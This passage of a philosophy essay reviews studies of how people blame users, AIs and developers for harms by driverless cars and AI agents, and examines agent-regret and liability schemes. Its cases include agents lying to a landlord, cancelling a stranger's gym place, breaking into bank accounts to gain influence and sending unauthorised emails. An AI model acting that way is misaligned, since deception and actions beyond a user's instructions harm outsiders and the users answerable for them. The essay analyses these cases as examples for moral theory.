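Approval can also affect what an agent does next. Many agents keep notes about what their users liked, so a user who replies "great work" to a dirty trick may get more of them. Even if the agent keeps no notes, a user who knows what it does and gives it the next task with the same instruction can't claim ignorance. The investor in *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* approves trades without knowing that anything is wrong with them, so she isn't ratifying the harm in the moral sense. Andrew, in the gym case, repudiated what his agent had done when he told it to undo the cancellation.

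## How other people blame the user

Andrew told his agent to put the stranger back on the gym's waitlist, and Florian Roth criticized him anyway. A user whose AI harms someone faces the judgment of victims, neighbours and perhaps jurors, whatever philosophers conclude. Psychologists study such judgments by giving people a short story about a harm and asking who was responsible. People mostly blame the AI in some experiments and the human involved in others.

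### Driverless taxis and ordinary ones

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people on a crash much like the one in the car case. A car hits and injures a pedestrian who has suddenly stepped into a city street. Some participants read that the person inside owned the car, which drove itself. Others read about a passenger in a driverless taxi or in a taxi with a human driver. The driverless cars had no steering wheel or pedals, so their occupants had no more control over the driving than the passenger in the human-driven taxi.

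The taxi passenger was there for comparison, because hardly anyone thinks a taxi passenger is responsible for the driver's mistakes. In an earlier study by Bennett and colleagues, about a third of participants blamed the person in a fully automated car, but the story called that person the driver and mentioned a phone call at the time of the crash. If people judge a passenger in a driverless car more harshly than a taxi passenger, the word "driver" can't be the reason.

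In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the occupant and another party, either the driver of an ordinary taxi or, in the other cases, a company. They did this separately for causing the injury, deserving blame and being legally responsible. Zhai and colleagues averaged the three answers because they were so similar. Participants gave the most points to owners and the fewest to passengers in ordinary taxis. Across five of the experiments, owners scored 1.07 standard deviations above ordinary passengers, and driverless-taxi passengers scored 0.67 above them. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.67 means that the average rating for driverless-taxi passengers was higher than about three-quarters of the ratings for ordinary passengers. Even so, participants did not hold the occupants mainly responsible.

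The pattern was the same in an experiment where participants rated only the occupant, on a scale from 1 to 10. The experiment used separate ratings because an ordinary taxi has a human driver, and any points given to him can't go to the passenger. The pattern also appeared when participants imagined being the occupant, and in both China and South Korea.

The extra blame placed on users of driverless cars does not seem to come from a mistaken belief that they are in charge of the car. Before participants read about the crash, Zhai and colleagues asked them how far the occupant controlled the journey, and the ratings were about the same for all three kinds of occupant. Ownership also cannot explain why driverless-taxi passengers were blamed more than ordinary taxi passengers, since neither owned the taxi.

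Foresight explained the difference better. In the last experiment, 369 people rated whether the occupant should have expected such an accident and its consequences. They expected the most foresight of owners and the least of ordinary passengers. Statistically, this accounts for about 40 per cent of the extra responsibility assigned to owners and 45 per cent of that assigned to driverless-taxi passengers. But the influence could run the other way, because already blaming someone may lead people to decide that he should have foreseen the accident.

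Another of the experiments suggests that foresight is less important. In this one, the user had ordered the car with an app and was still waiting for it when it hit the pedestrian. Participants blamed people waiting for a driverless taxi only about 0.2 points out of ten more than people waiting for an ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For owners, the difference was still 0.7 points. Someone who orders a driverless taxi can foresee as much while waiting for it as while riding in it, so participants who read about a passenger inside the taxi were probably reacting in part to the passenger's presence at the scene.

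### Henry Brown and the bank

In the taxi experiments, participants could not blame the AI itself. In the money case, Carro and Lagnado let participants rate the blame of each party, including the AI, on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The 50 people in the first study gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Henry Brown 45.

Participants disagreed widely about how much Brown was to blame. The standard deviation of his ratings was about 35, and it would have been about 50 if half the participants had answered 0 and half 100. Many must therefore have rated his blame well above or well below 45.

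The second study varied how much Brown decided. These are the average ratings for blame:

| What Brown did | Brown | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told it only to make money quickly | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Told it about his political plans and his need for funds | 49.4 | 73.2 |

As one would expect, participants saw Brown as the main culprit when he ordered the break-in. The last row is more surprising, because there he asked for nothing and the AI decided by itself that money would increase its influence. If participants had thought the vague instruction careless, they should have blamed him less when he gave no instruction. Perhaps they thought he shouldn't have been using such a system at all, or chose the middle of the scale because they were unsure. Each group had only about 50 people, so the study could also have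 missed a modest difference.

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money quickly and he decided to rob the bank. The next table combines the vague instruction in both versions:

| | Blame for giving the instruction | Blame for choosing the robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49.7 | 93.9 |
| AI | 25.9 | 73.8 |

Participants put more blame on whoever chose the robbery, but they blamed a human 20 to 24 points more than an AI in the same role. So the AI received more blame than Brown in the original story because of what it did, and that result doesn't show that people would rather blame machines.

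Participants blamed Brown less when there was another human to blame. The fourth study added the developer who skipped the security tests, and participants rated the developer's blame at 82.2, the AI's at 68.5 and Brown's at 36.4, down from 49.7 in the second study. The drop is odd because the new story also made Brown look more careless. He went grocery shopping while the AI ran, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. When Brown ordered the break-in himself, his blame was about the same with or without a reckless developer. The 13-point drop is barely statistically significant, and it comes from comparing people recruited for two different studies.

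Participants blamed the AI about as much when they could also blame the developer. If they had been using "the AI" as shorthand for the company that made it, they should have moved much of that blame to the developer.

Many people seem willing to judge machines morally. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about the bombing of surrendering soldiers. Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI, and the differences between countries were very small. They were also fairly willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who used it. Most participants apparently did not share the view that only a moral agent can commit a wrong.

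### Sharing a job with a machine

In some experiments, a human and an AI work on the same task, and the human tends to get more of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with a total of 1,801 people. In each, two teammates at a bank process loans, and an investigation finds that their team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. One teammate is always human, and the other is either another human or an AI. Nothing in the story suggests which of them made the mistake.

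Participants moved a slider to divide responsibility between an employee and a teammate. They gave the employee 51 to 55 points out of 100 when the teammate was a colleague, and about 65 when it was an AI. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely put the wrong file numbers on applications. People who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague.

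Nyilasy and colleagues trace much of this to autonomy. Participants thought the AI was less free to choose its actions than a human colleague, and this difference accounts for about 44 per cent of the effect in the experiment that measured it. How much of a mind they thought the AI had did not help explain their answers.

The slider is a serious weakness, because every point taken from the AI had to go to the human. A participant who thought nobody was to blame could only leave it in the middle. One who thought that software can't be responsible for anything had to push it towards the employee, even with no reason to think the employee had done anything wrong. The experiments show that people are reluctant to leave responsibility with a machine when a human is the only alternative, but not that people think worse of someone for working with AI.

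Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, avoided this problem by using a separate scale for each party. In each of their stories, a pedestrian died, and the car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first one's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that one, and it hardly mattered whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies.

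This happened mainly because people blamed the machine less when it was paired with a human. A machine that drove towards the pedestrian scored 68 for blame when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human, although it had made the same mistake. The human's extra blame was much smaller, at 2.6 points, in the last study, in which a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic newspaper articles. Such a small difference is weak support for Awad and colleagues' worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers.

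The humans in these stories were also supposed to be driving or watching the road. A passive occupant has no such job, and people seem to take this into account. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that participants blamed drivers of ordinary cars more than users of autonomous ones for the same harm. They also blamed soldiers more for what the soldiers did themselves than for what robots did in their place. The less the human had to do with the harm, or knew about the programming behind it, the more participants blamed manufacturers and their executives. The results were similar whether participants rated each party separately or divided the total blame among them.

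People can hold a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI was assisting, even if the AI only gave warnings. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. When the car crashed, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower on a 200-point scale if the assistant was on than if it was off. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, they gave the two roughly equal credit.

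In a second study, 194 people read the same crash story with a warning device that did not use AI. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points when the device was on, which the main analysis did not count as a reliable change, and participants assigned no extra responsibility to the device. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool, even though participants described the AI as a tool too. The evidence is clear that participants assigned extra responsibility to the AI assistant but not to the device. It is less clear that the AI reduced the driver's responsibility more than the device did, since the drops of 28 points with the AI and 17 with the device are not far apart.

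### What each study compares

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once one asks whom each study compares with whom:

| Comparison | Who gets more blame or responsibility | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A user and an AI that chose to commit a crime | The AI | Carro and Lagnado |
| A driverless-taxi passenger and an ordinary taxi passenger | The driverless-taxi passenger | Zhai and colleagues |
| The user of an autonomous car and the driver of an ordinary one | The driver | McManus and colleagues |
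| An employee working with an AI and one working with a colleague | The employee working with an AI | Nyilasy and colleagues |
| A human and a machine that share the driving and both make mistakes | The human | Awad and colleagues |

Suppose people gave 5 points of blame for a crash to a passenger in an ordinary taxi, 25 to a passenger in a driverless taxi, 70 to the driverless taxi's AI and 80 to the driver of an ordinary car. These numbers are invented, but they fit the first three rows. The user, here the driverless-taxi passenger, gets less blame than the AI or a human driver but more than a passenger whose driver is human.

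The comparisons don't explain why participants gave Brown less blame than the AI but gave the bank employee nearly twice as much responsibility as the AI beside her. The reason is probably that Brown's AI had clearly chosen the crime, whereas nobody knew whether the employee or the AI had made the mistake with the loans. When it is unclear who did what, people seem to assume that the human had more say. The role-swap experiment supports this, since participants blamed the human more than the AI for doing the same thing.

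Nobody seems to have tested a story like the rental case, but these results suggest how observers would react. At first the rival knows only that the landlord received a false message from the man's email account, and will naturally suppose that the man wrote it. If the man can show that he asked only for the flat and that the agent added the lie, people will probably put most of the blame on the agent. They may still think worse of him than if a human letting agent had told the same lie for him. Similarly, César Hidalgo and colleagues, whose work Zhai and colleagues discuss, found that people held a company more responsible for obscene advertising pictures if it had used a machine to make them than if it had hired a person.

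### From blame to desert

These findings matter to philosophers as well as psychologists, because philosophers test their principles against judgments about particular cases. The knowledge condition is convincing largely because it seems wrong to blame John, who mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch. If thousands of people assign some responsibility to passengers who couldn't steer, a principle under which those passengers bear none may be too simple.

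The participants' reasoning was fairly close to that of philosophers who trace blame to an earlier choice. They thought that people who use a driverless taxi should expect that it might crash, and didn't imagine that passengers controlled it. Observers also respond to most of the things that ought to affect blame. They blame Brown far more when he orders the crime, drivers more when they make a mistake, and users less when they didn't know how the machine's makers had programmed it. It would be strange to trust these judgments only when they agree with a theory.

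It is less certain what the participants meant. Someone who gives the owner of a driverless car three out of ten for blame may think the owner behaved badly, or only that the owner should help pay for the injury, as a dog's owner should when the dog bites someone. Zhai and colleagues asked about blame and legal responsibility separately, but the answers were so similar that participants may not have distinguished between the two. If many were thinking about who should pay, the results are consistent with the passenger having done nothing wrong.

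It also doesn't help much that many people agree. Averaging reduces errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. With a standard deviation of 35, the standard error of the average falls from about 5 points with 50 ratings (35 ÷ √50) to about 0.5 with 5,000. But if everyone overrates Brown's blame by 10 points, the average of 5,000 ratings will still be about 10 points too high.

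Errors that people share show up when blame changes but nothing relevant about the user does. The clearest example is Carro and Lagnado's fifth study, which described the AI as a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. Brown's vague instruction, knowledge and actions were the same as before, but his average blame was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the story presented the AI as a single system. How somebody describes the software can't change how much blame Brown deserves. The two figures again come from different studies, but a gap of more than 21 points is unlikely to be chance.

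The passenger who waits on the pavement is another example. Any blame she deserves for choosing a driverless taxi comes from ordering it. Being inside when it hits someone may give her a duty to call an ambulance, but it can't make that choice worse. Observers who blame her more for being there are treating her as a moral crumple zone. The drivers in Longin and colleagues' study may have been blamed too little, though this case is less certain. A driver who gets a useful warning has less excuse for crashing, so if the assistant's advice was good, participants should have judged him more harshly.

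Judgments about foresight also depend on factual beliefs, which can be wrong. Zhai and colleagues suggest that participants saw riding in a driverless car as riskier than taking an ordinary taxi. That is a sensible assumption about an untested car. But suppose that ordinary taxis injure a pedestrian once in a million trips and driverless ones once in two million. A passenger who picks the driverless taxi then halves the risk to pedestrians, and has half as much reason to expect an injury. Someone who blames her for taking a risk is mistaken about the facts, so their judgment is no evidence that she deserves blame.

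The same test is less favorable to users of AI agents. An agent may do things to outsiders that its user never asked for, and this is now fairly well known. An observer can therefore reasonably think that the man in the rental case should have expected trouble. The fact that people blame him is much better evidence that he deserves blame than it is in the passenger's case.

Kneer and Christen point out that people can misplace blame by blaming humans who took every precaution or by excusing humans who should answer for what happened. The driverless-taxi passenger risks being blamed unfairly, while Brown may be blamed too little. His rating fell when a negligent developer appeared, although the developer's negligence did not make his own conduct more careful. Protecting users from all blame would therefore be unfair to the people their machines harm.

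Zhai and colleagues recommend insurance and public discussion to reduce the blame on users of driverless cars. Awad and colleagues prefer national safety rules to standards set by juries, since they expect jurors to focus on the driver and excuse the manufacturer. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the fault on the driver, but it also punished Tesla. Those jurors heard evidence about the company's conduct, whereas participants in these experiments read a short story and answered using a few sliders. Someone who has read only a headline is in much the same position as the participants, and has good reason, before blaming the user, to find out what the user knew and could have done.

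## Guilt and distress without fault

Darin Strauss was eighteen and driving at a safe speed when a classmate on a bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car and was killed. The police decided that he was not at fault, and he did not blame himself either. But according to Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, he felt guilty for decades simply because he had killed someone. A user whose AI system harms someone may be just as free of fault and feel just as bad. It is less clear whether the feeling makes sense for the user, who did not carry out the harmful act.

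### Six ways to feel bad about a harm

In everyday speech, most of these feelings go by the name of guilt, but they are about different things:

- Guilt is about something one did. Bruno and colleagues (2023) sum it up in the thought "I did a bad thing". If the man in the rental case suspected that his agent would lie and let it, he ought to feel guilty.
- Shame is about the kind of person one is, often as other people see it. The man might be ashamed to run into his rival. Bruno and colleagues cite evidence that guilt tends to make people put things right, while shame makes them defensive.
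- Bystander's regret is the wish that things had gone differently. Anyone who reads about the taxi's crash in a newspaper can feel it.
- Agent-regret, Bernard Williams's term, belongs to the person who caused the harm, even blamelessly.
- Moral distress arises when people know the right thing to do but something prevents them from doing it. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984 for nurses whose hospitals stood in their way. Andrew may have felt a little of it when he could not give the stranger's place back.
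- Moral injury is lasting damage to a person's conscience or trust after they have done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their deepest values. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea while treating Vietnam veterans. A gym waitlist won't cause it, but a car that kills a child in front of its passenger might.

Ferguson (2024), in *Feeling Responsible*, describes another feeling, between that of a bystander and that of the person who caused the harm. Martha learns about the atomic bombs in a history class, then finds out from her parents that her late grandfather helped build them. She did nothing, but she is more than a bystander. Ferguson calls her feeling social-regret, and thinks it can fit when a relative, a friend or an institution one belongs to has done harm. It would fit the flatmate who moves into the flat and later learns how his friend's agent secured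 it. It fits the friend less well, because his connection to the agent isn't a social one. If the friend has reason to feel more than a bystander does, it must be because of something he did.

### The lorry driver and the person beside him

Williams, like Nagel, used the example of a faultless lorry driver who runs over a child. Williams wrote that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by telling him he couldn't have helped it, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily. In a passage that Goetze (2022) quotes in *Mind the Gap*, Williams says that there is "something special about his relation to this happening", which the absence of fault does not remove.

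The taxi passenger looks much more like the spectator in the cab than like the driver. Williams allows that this spectator might feel somewhat as the driver does if he thinks he could have prevented the accident. The taxi passenger can truthfully think this, because the car would not have been on that road if she had taken the bus. *Reasons for Regret* puts this kind of thought at the core of agent-regret. It argues, against Williams, that the person thinks "how much better if I had done otherwise", not merely that things might have gone better.

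But far too many people could have that thought. Suppose I ring a friend as he is leaving home, we talk for two minutes, and he then hits a child he would otherwise have missed. It would have been better if I hadn't rung, and I may lie awake over it, but I am not in his position. My call was only one of countless events without which the accident would not have happened.

A user is more closely connected to the harm than that, because the AI caused it while doing what she asked. The taxi was on that road because she had told it where to go. The same is true of a passenger in an ordinary taxi, but there the driver is the obvious person to feel agent-regret. In a driverless taxi, the passenger made the only human decision about that particular trip, since the engineers' decisions were about millions of trips. She therefore has more reason to feel agent-regret than an ordinary taxi passenger,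 though much less than Williams's driver.

### Driver, owner, rider and sleeper

Changing the lorry driver's case a little at a time shows what the feeling depends on. The first variation replaces him with the owner of a driverless car, who sets a route past a school because it is quicker and then reads a book. The route is a reasonable choice, but the car kills a child who runs into the road. The owner did not drive the car into the child, but he chose the car, the road and the time of day.

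Owners may also feel that they have to answer for the machine itself. For *The crash of emotions*, Kotašková, Azzamová and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people in a central European city about ordinary crashes and near-crashes. The conversation usually turned to who was at fault rather than what had gone wrong. One interviewee, Jason, imagined his steering snapping and his car running into a bus stop. He said it would not be his fault, but people could blame him "because it's my car".

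Unlike the owner, a robotaxi rider chose only the destination and when to leave. If she had ordered a minute later, a different car would have come. She can regret taking the trip, but it would be strange for her to regret how the car drove. She will probably be more shaken than an owner who had sent his car out empty, because she was there. But a friend in the back seat, who saw just as much and ordered nothing, would probably be shaken too, so some of what the rider feels must be shock rather than guilt.

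Finally, suppose that the man in the rental case gives his AI agent its task and goes to bed, and the agent emails the landlord at three in the morning. The man still has a part in what happened, even though he was asleep. Suppose a woman leaves a slow cooker on overnight, as its instructions allow, and a hidden fault starts a fire that kills a neighbour. She would surely think "I left it on", and having been asleep would be no comfort, because she regrets something she did while awake. The man's relation to the email is similar, since he assigned the task while awake. The message also went out in his name and got him what he wanted.

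So the sleeping user has more reason for agent-regret than the wide-awake rider, because that reason depends on what a person started. He will probably feel less, though, since how strongly people react depends a good deal on what they saw.

### The case against agent-regret

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it matches its object, as fear matches danger. Ferguson borrows a distinction from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson between an emotion's shape and its size. A passenger's regret might be the right kind of feeling but far too strong if it kept her indoors for a year.

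Sceptics think that agent-regret without fault is the wrong kind of feeling altogether. Their argument, a version of the doubt that Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, takes up, runs roughly as follows:

- A painful feeling about oneself is fitting only if one has done something wrong.
- The faultless driver has done nothing wrong, and only bad luck separates him from a bystander.
- Therefore he has reason to feel only what a bystander should feel.

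Jacobson reaches a similar position from the meaning of regret. According to Ferguson, he holds that all regret concerns one's own errors, so a bystander feels dismay, not regret. A driver who made no error would then have nothing to regret. If the argument applies to the driver, it applies even more strongly to a passenger who never touched the controls.

The first premise is the weak point. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, points out that people are disappointed in themselves for fumbling a ball or botching an experiment, and proud when they fix a tap. All of these depend heavily on luck and involve no moral fault, yet few people think such feelings are irrational unless they are excessive. If people can reasonably feel bad about themselves for dropping a ball, it would be odd if they could not reasonably feel the same way over a death.

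### Wolf's nameless virtue

Wolf imagines the careless driver with the unchecked brakes reasoning calmly, after the child's death, that thousands of people are just as negligent every day and that he is no worse than they are. She thinks he may be right, and may even be blaming himself enough. But she is appalled that he treats the death as having little to do with him, as if nothing beyond his own will were part of him.

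She contrasts him with people who take more responsibility than an impartial observer would assign to them, such as someone who breaks a vase and offers to pay for it even though it is unclear who was at fault. Wolf considers this a virtue, though she can't find a name for it. It resembles generosity because it means giving more than justice requires. It also involves accepting that we live among other people and affect them by accident as well as on purpose. If a witness offered to pay for the vase, we might admire the offer but find it puzzling, whereas we expect it from the person who broke it.

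This answers the sceptics without claiming that bad luck makes anyone more blameworthy. It also explains why friends should console the driver, although they would be disturbed if he needed no consoling. It implies a modest response from the taxi passenger, because Wolf adds that taking responsibility for ever more distant harms does not make a person better. It seems about right for the passenger to think of the pedestrian often and want to know how he is getting on, but she would be claiming too much if she told everybody that she ran a man over.

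Wolf says that guilt is out of place when we have done nothing wrong. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, agrees, and thinks that faultless harm calls for agent-regret instead. Zhao would reply that people like Strauss often do feel guilt about outcomes. Perhaps Strauss was feeling agent-regret, for which English has no everyday word. The label matters to a user because people who feel guilty tend to look for what they did wrong, and a passenger who mistakes her regret for guilt may convince herself that she was at fault when she wasn't.

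Wolf thinks that when someone has been careless and has also caused harm, they feel an inseparable mixture of guilt and agent-regret. The man in the rental case would probably feel this way if his only instruction to his agent was to get the flat. He would have some reason for each feeling, and he could learn little about how careless he had been from how bad he felt.

### Moral entanglement

Goetze offers a different explanation, using the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had failed to grasp something about being parents. They didn't pour the gravy, but they have influenced the child in so many ways that nobody can say exactly where their agency ends and the child's begins. Goetze calls this moral entanglement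 and argues that it gives people reason to take responsibility for behaviour that isn't their own.

Goetze writes mainly about computing professionals, who choose an AI system's training data and goals, but also mentions users, because they decide where to use a system. The argument fits some users of agents very well. MJ Rathbun's operator could not fully explain where the agent's combativeness had come from. If the man in the rental case had given his agent years of old emails to imitate, he might not be able to say how much of its message to the landlord was his own style. The taxi passenger can easily tell which part was hers, because she chose the destination and the company's car did everything else.

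Entanglement is less convincing as a general account of what users should feel. If the agent's records showed exactly where the lie came from, the uncertainty would disappear, but the man would still have reason to regret having set the agent to work. Goetze also holds that entanglement is stronger when the role connecting a person to the harm is more central to their identity, which is why parents have more to answer for than citizens do. That seems to excuse the wrong people, since a hobbyist devoted to his agent would have more reason to take responsibility than someone who installed the same agent and never thought about it again.

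Wolf's account avoids both problems because it starts from what a person did. It supports the middle position that the taxi passenger has nothing to feel guilty about but has reason to feel more than a newspaper reader does.

### What people expect occupants to feel

Ordinary people seem to hold something like this middle position, although they express it in terms of guilt. *Guilt Without Fault* (Aguiar, Hannikainen and Aguilar Barriga, 2022) reports three studies of accidents involving ordinary and driverless cars. In the first, judgments of responsibility were more closely associated with expressions of guilt than with sadness, remorse or anger.

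The second study compared participants' views on a general principle, the control condition, with their judgments about particular accidents. Participants mostly endorsed the principle and said that the occupants of a driverless car should not feel guilty about an accident, but they still attributed guilt to the occupants when judging particular accidents. The third study confirmed this result.

Aguiar and colleagues see a conflict here between how people reason about guilt and how they experience it, but the answers are compatible. I can expect a widow to feel guilty for being out shopping when her husband died, and also think she has no reason to. Some participants may have expected the occupants to feel agent-regret and called it guilt because they had no better word. Either way, the participants were attributing feelings to other people, which is weak evidence of what occupants would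 feel.

In the third study, participants also considered passengers in a driverless car more legally liable than passengers in an ordinary car, and even more liable than the ordinary car's driver. They did so especially when Aguiar and colleagues had prompted them to think about the passengers' feelings of guilt. This is surprising because McManus and colleagues found that people blame drivers of ordinary cars more than users of autonomous ones, though blame and legal liability are not the same. It is also rather worrying that thinking about guilt seems to have made the passengers look more liable, even though participants thought the passengers should not feel guilty.

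Feeling guilty can also improve a person's reputation. The blog Ethics and Psychology (2021) reproduces a summary of experiments on pure accidents, such as spilling coffee on someone. Observers rated people who felt guilty about the accident as better people, less to blame for it, and less likely to do wrong in future than people who didn't. So a passenger who says how terrible she feels may seem kind to people, though a juror may think she is liable.

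Bruno and colleagues asked 183 people about their own emotions, again in imagined crashes. Each person read twelve dilemmas, six as the driver and six as a passenger in a fully autonomous car. The option that saved the most people killed the participant in some dilemmas and protected them in others. Participants endorsed that option more often when it protected them, and more often when they were driving.

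Participants also rated their shame, guilt, anger and disgust. Bruno and colleagues had expected more shame and guilt after choices that protected the participant. They report that the option that saved the most people seemed "less moral, shameful, and blameworthy" when the participant died. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, take this to mean that it seemed more shameful. The wording more naturally means less shameful, which also matches what Bruno and colleagues had expected. People who die saving others also have little to be ashamed of. If that reading is right, the taxi passenger might be among the occupants who feel worst, because the swerve that injured the pedestrian saved her.

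Dong and colleagues instead studied how onlookers react to decisions made by a human driver or an AI. In one experiment, 254 people judged a choice between the lives of pedestrians, and in another, 269 people judged a choice that could cost the driver's life. Participants rated ten moral emotions, as well as how acceptable the decision was before and after they learned the outcome. Their reactions varied more when the driver's life was at stake. In that experiment, acceptability ratings were also more likely to fall after the outcome if a human had decided. Bad outcomes may therefore count more heavily against people than against machines. But participants were reacting to whoever made the decision, not to a passive occupant.

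### Feeling too little

Users may also feel less than they should. In *Driving with the Machine* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Story describes a ride with Charlie, a former student who calls his Tesla's self-driving software Ego. Ego drove jerkily, and Charlie kept grabbing the wheel. Charlie said he would feel "100% responsible" if he hit someone while he wasn't paying attention, and probably mostly responsible even if he had been.

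Story doubts that this attitude will last. As cars become more reliable, their users will be tempted to think they are as blameless as spectators. Story grants that they may be right, but finds it unsavoury to stop there, because the user chose to take the car out and a spectator did not. Charlie was only predicting his feelings, and the car in question constantly reminded him of its faults. A person who dozes in a smoother car will get few such reminders.

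Research on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, gives some support to Story's worry. Psychologists measure this sense by asking people how much control they felt or by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to judge this interval to be shorter when they acted voluntarily, so researchers use the shortening as an implicit measure, which doesn't require people to report how much control they felt.

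Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) used both measures while participants supervised a simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. Participants' sense of agency weakened on both measures as the autopilot did more. But the two measures can diverge. When Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall (2011) had people share a simple task with a computer, the shortening of perceived time seems to have disappeared even for effects that participants said they had caused themselves.

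*Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) summarises several studies in which people felt less agency when they saw an AI as having more, though their actual control had not changed. People also tended to shift responsibility to the AI. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, by contrast, useless extra options made overseers feel more responsible. A user who feels no responsibility may therefore be as mistaken as one who feels too much.

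The experiments don't show that such users will feel little regret afterwards, because they measure how people feel while they are pressing keys or watching a screen. Having no control over the bicycle did not lessen Strauss's regret. But Strauss saw whom he had hit, while the man in the rental case may never learn his rival's name. With AI agents, this distance from the victim is probably a stronger reason to expect too little regret than any change in the user's sense of agency.

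### After a real harm

Almost all of this evidence comes from imagined accidents or harmless laboratory tasks, and there seems to be no published study of how users feel after their own agent has harmed an outsider. Researchers use the term "AI guilt" for a different feeling, which *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes as unease about using generative AI at all, for example among school pupils who worry that it misrepresents their skills.

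The closest evidence is probably a laboratory study by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), *Assistant or Actor?*, in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The agent's mistakes bothered the students less than its doing things they would not have authorised, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The reaction was strongest when the agent had to write and send an email to a professor. For this task, students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 on average on a five-point scale, and their wish that it would ask before acting at 4.65.

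Unlike agent-regret, delegation regret does not require a victim. The email account was a test account and the documents were invented, so the students had nobody to feel sorry for. They still thought, as a user would after a real harm, that they should not have let the agent do that.

Train drivers are partly comparable to robotaxi riders, since they can't steer and often can't stop in time. Richard Farmer and colleagues (1992) interviewed London Underground drivers a month after someone had jumped or fallen in front of their train, and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in about one in six. This shows that people can suffer badly over deaths they could not prevent. But these drivers were operating the train, while a robotaxi rider is more like a passenger.

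SFist (2025) reported that a driverless Waymo taxi ran over a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco at the end of November. A passenger wrote about it on Reddit. In posts quoted by Futurism, the passenger described crying children and a screaming wife, and added, "Called the police. Crowd is gathering not sure what to do." According to MotorBiscuit, the passenger later said it would be a while before the children were willing to ride in a Waymo again, and suggested that the company check on passengers when a car detects panicked screaming.

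These posts express shock and helplessness, and none of the quoted remarks mentions guilt. That is slim evidence about one anonymous family, and people don't post everything they feel. The passenger's accounts also differ on what they saw. In one quoted by Mission Local, the passenger did not notice the dog before the impact. The posts most clearly express something close to moral distress. The passenger wanted to help but did not know how, and there was no driver to get out and take charge.

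## What a blameless user still owes

The pedestrian in the car case has medical bills and lost wages whether or not the taxi passenger did anything wrong. Somebody has to bear that loss even when nobody is to blame, and it will be the pedestrian unless someone else pays. We can ask a person to pay without accusing them of anything. An insurance premium, unlike a speeding fine, doesn't imply that the driver did something wrong.

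### Paying for the accident or for the risk

One way to hold the users of driverless cars responsible is to give them a duty to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this duty only as an interim arrangement, because it would keep blind people and many elderly people from using the cars, and because, as the cars improve, users might cause more accidents by intervening mistakenly than they prevent.

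The other two options drop the duty to watch. Both start from the idea that anyone who travels by car knowingly puts other people at risk. Under the first, a user whose car hits somebody is responsible for that accident. Under the second, users are responsible only for taking the risk. Since they all took it, they share the cost of every accident through a tax or compulsory insurance.

Suppose a million people use equally safe cars equally often. In one year, ten of the cars each injure a pedestrian. Each injury costs £200,000, so the total is £2 million.

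| | Each of the ten users pays | Each of the other 999,990 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the accident | £200,000 | Nothing |
| Responsibility for the risk | £2 | £2 |

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject holding the ten responsible for the accident because these users did nothing the others didn't do. They admit that we already treat drivers in much this way. Most people sometimes drive a little too fast, and we call it a small mistake unless a child runs out and is hit. Thomas Nagel's view of moral luck would support this practice, but only for drivers who were at fault.

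Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because driving puts others at risk, often unnecessarily. Nagel would then have to let luck count against everybody who drives, or explain why it suddenly matters a great deal once a driver is slightly careless. A defender of moral luck could answer that the outcome gradually matters more as the fault grows. But that doesn't help justify the £200,000 bill, because a user whose only fault is having taken a car would deserve hardly any extra blame for the accident.

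Making the user pay for an accident might still seem fair as a lottery, since every user faces the same 1 in 100,000 chance of the bill. Sensible users would buy insurance for about £2 each, so the two schemes would then cost almost the same. The schemes would differ when users had no insurance. If four of the ten users billed had no savings either, four pedestrians would get little or nothing.

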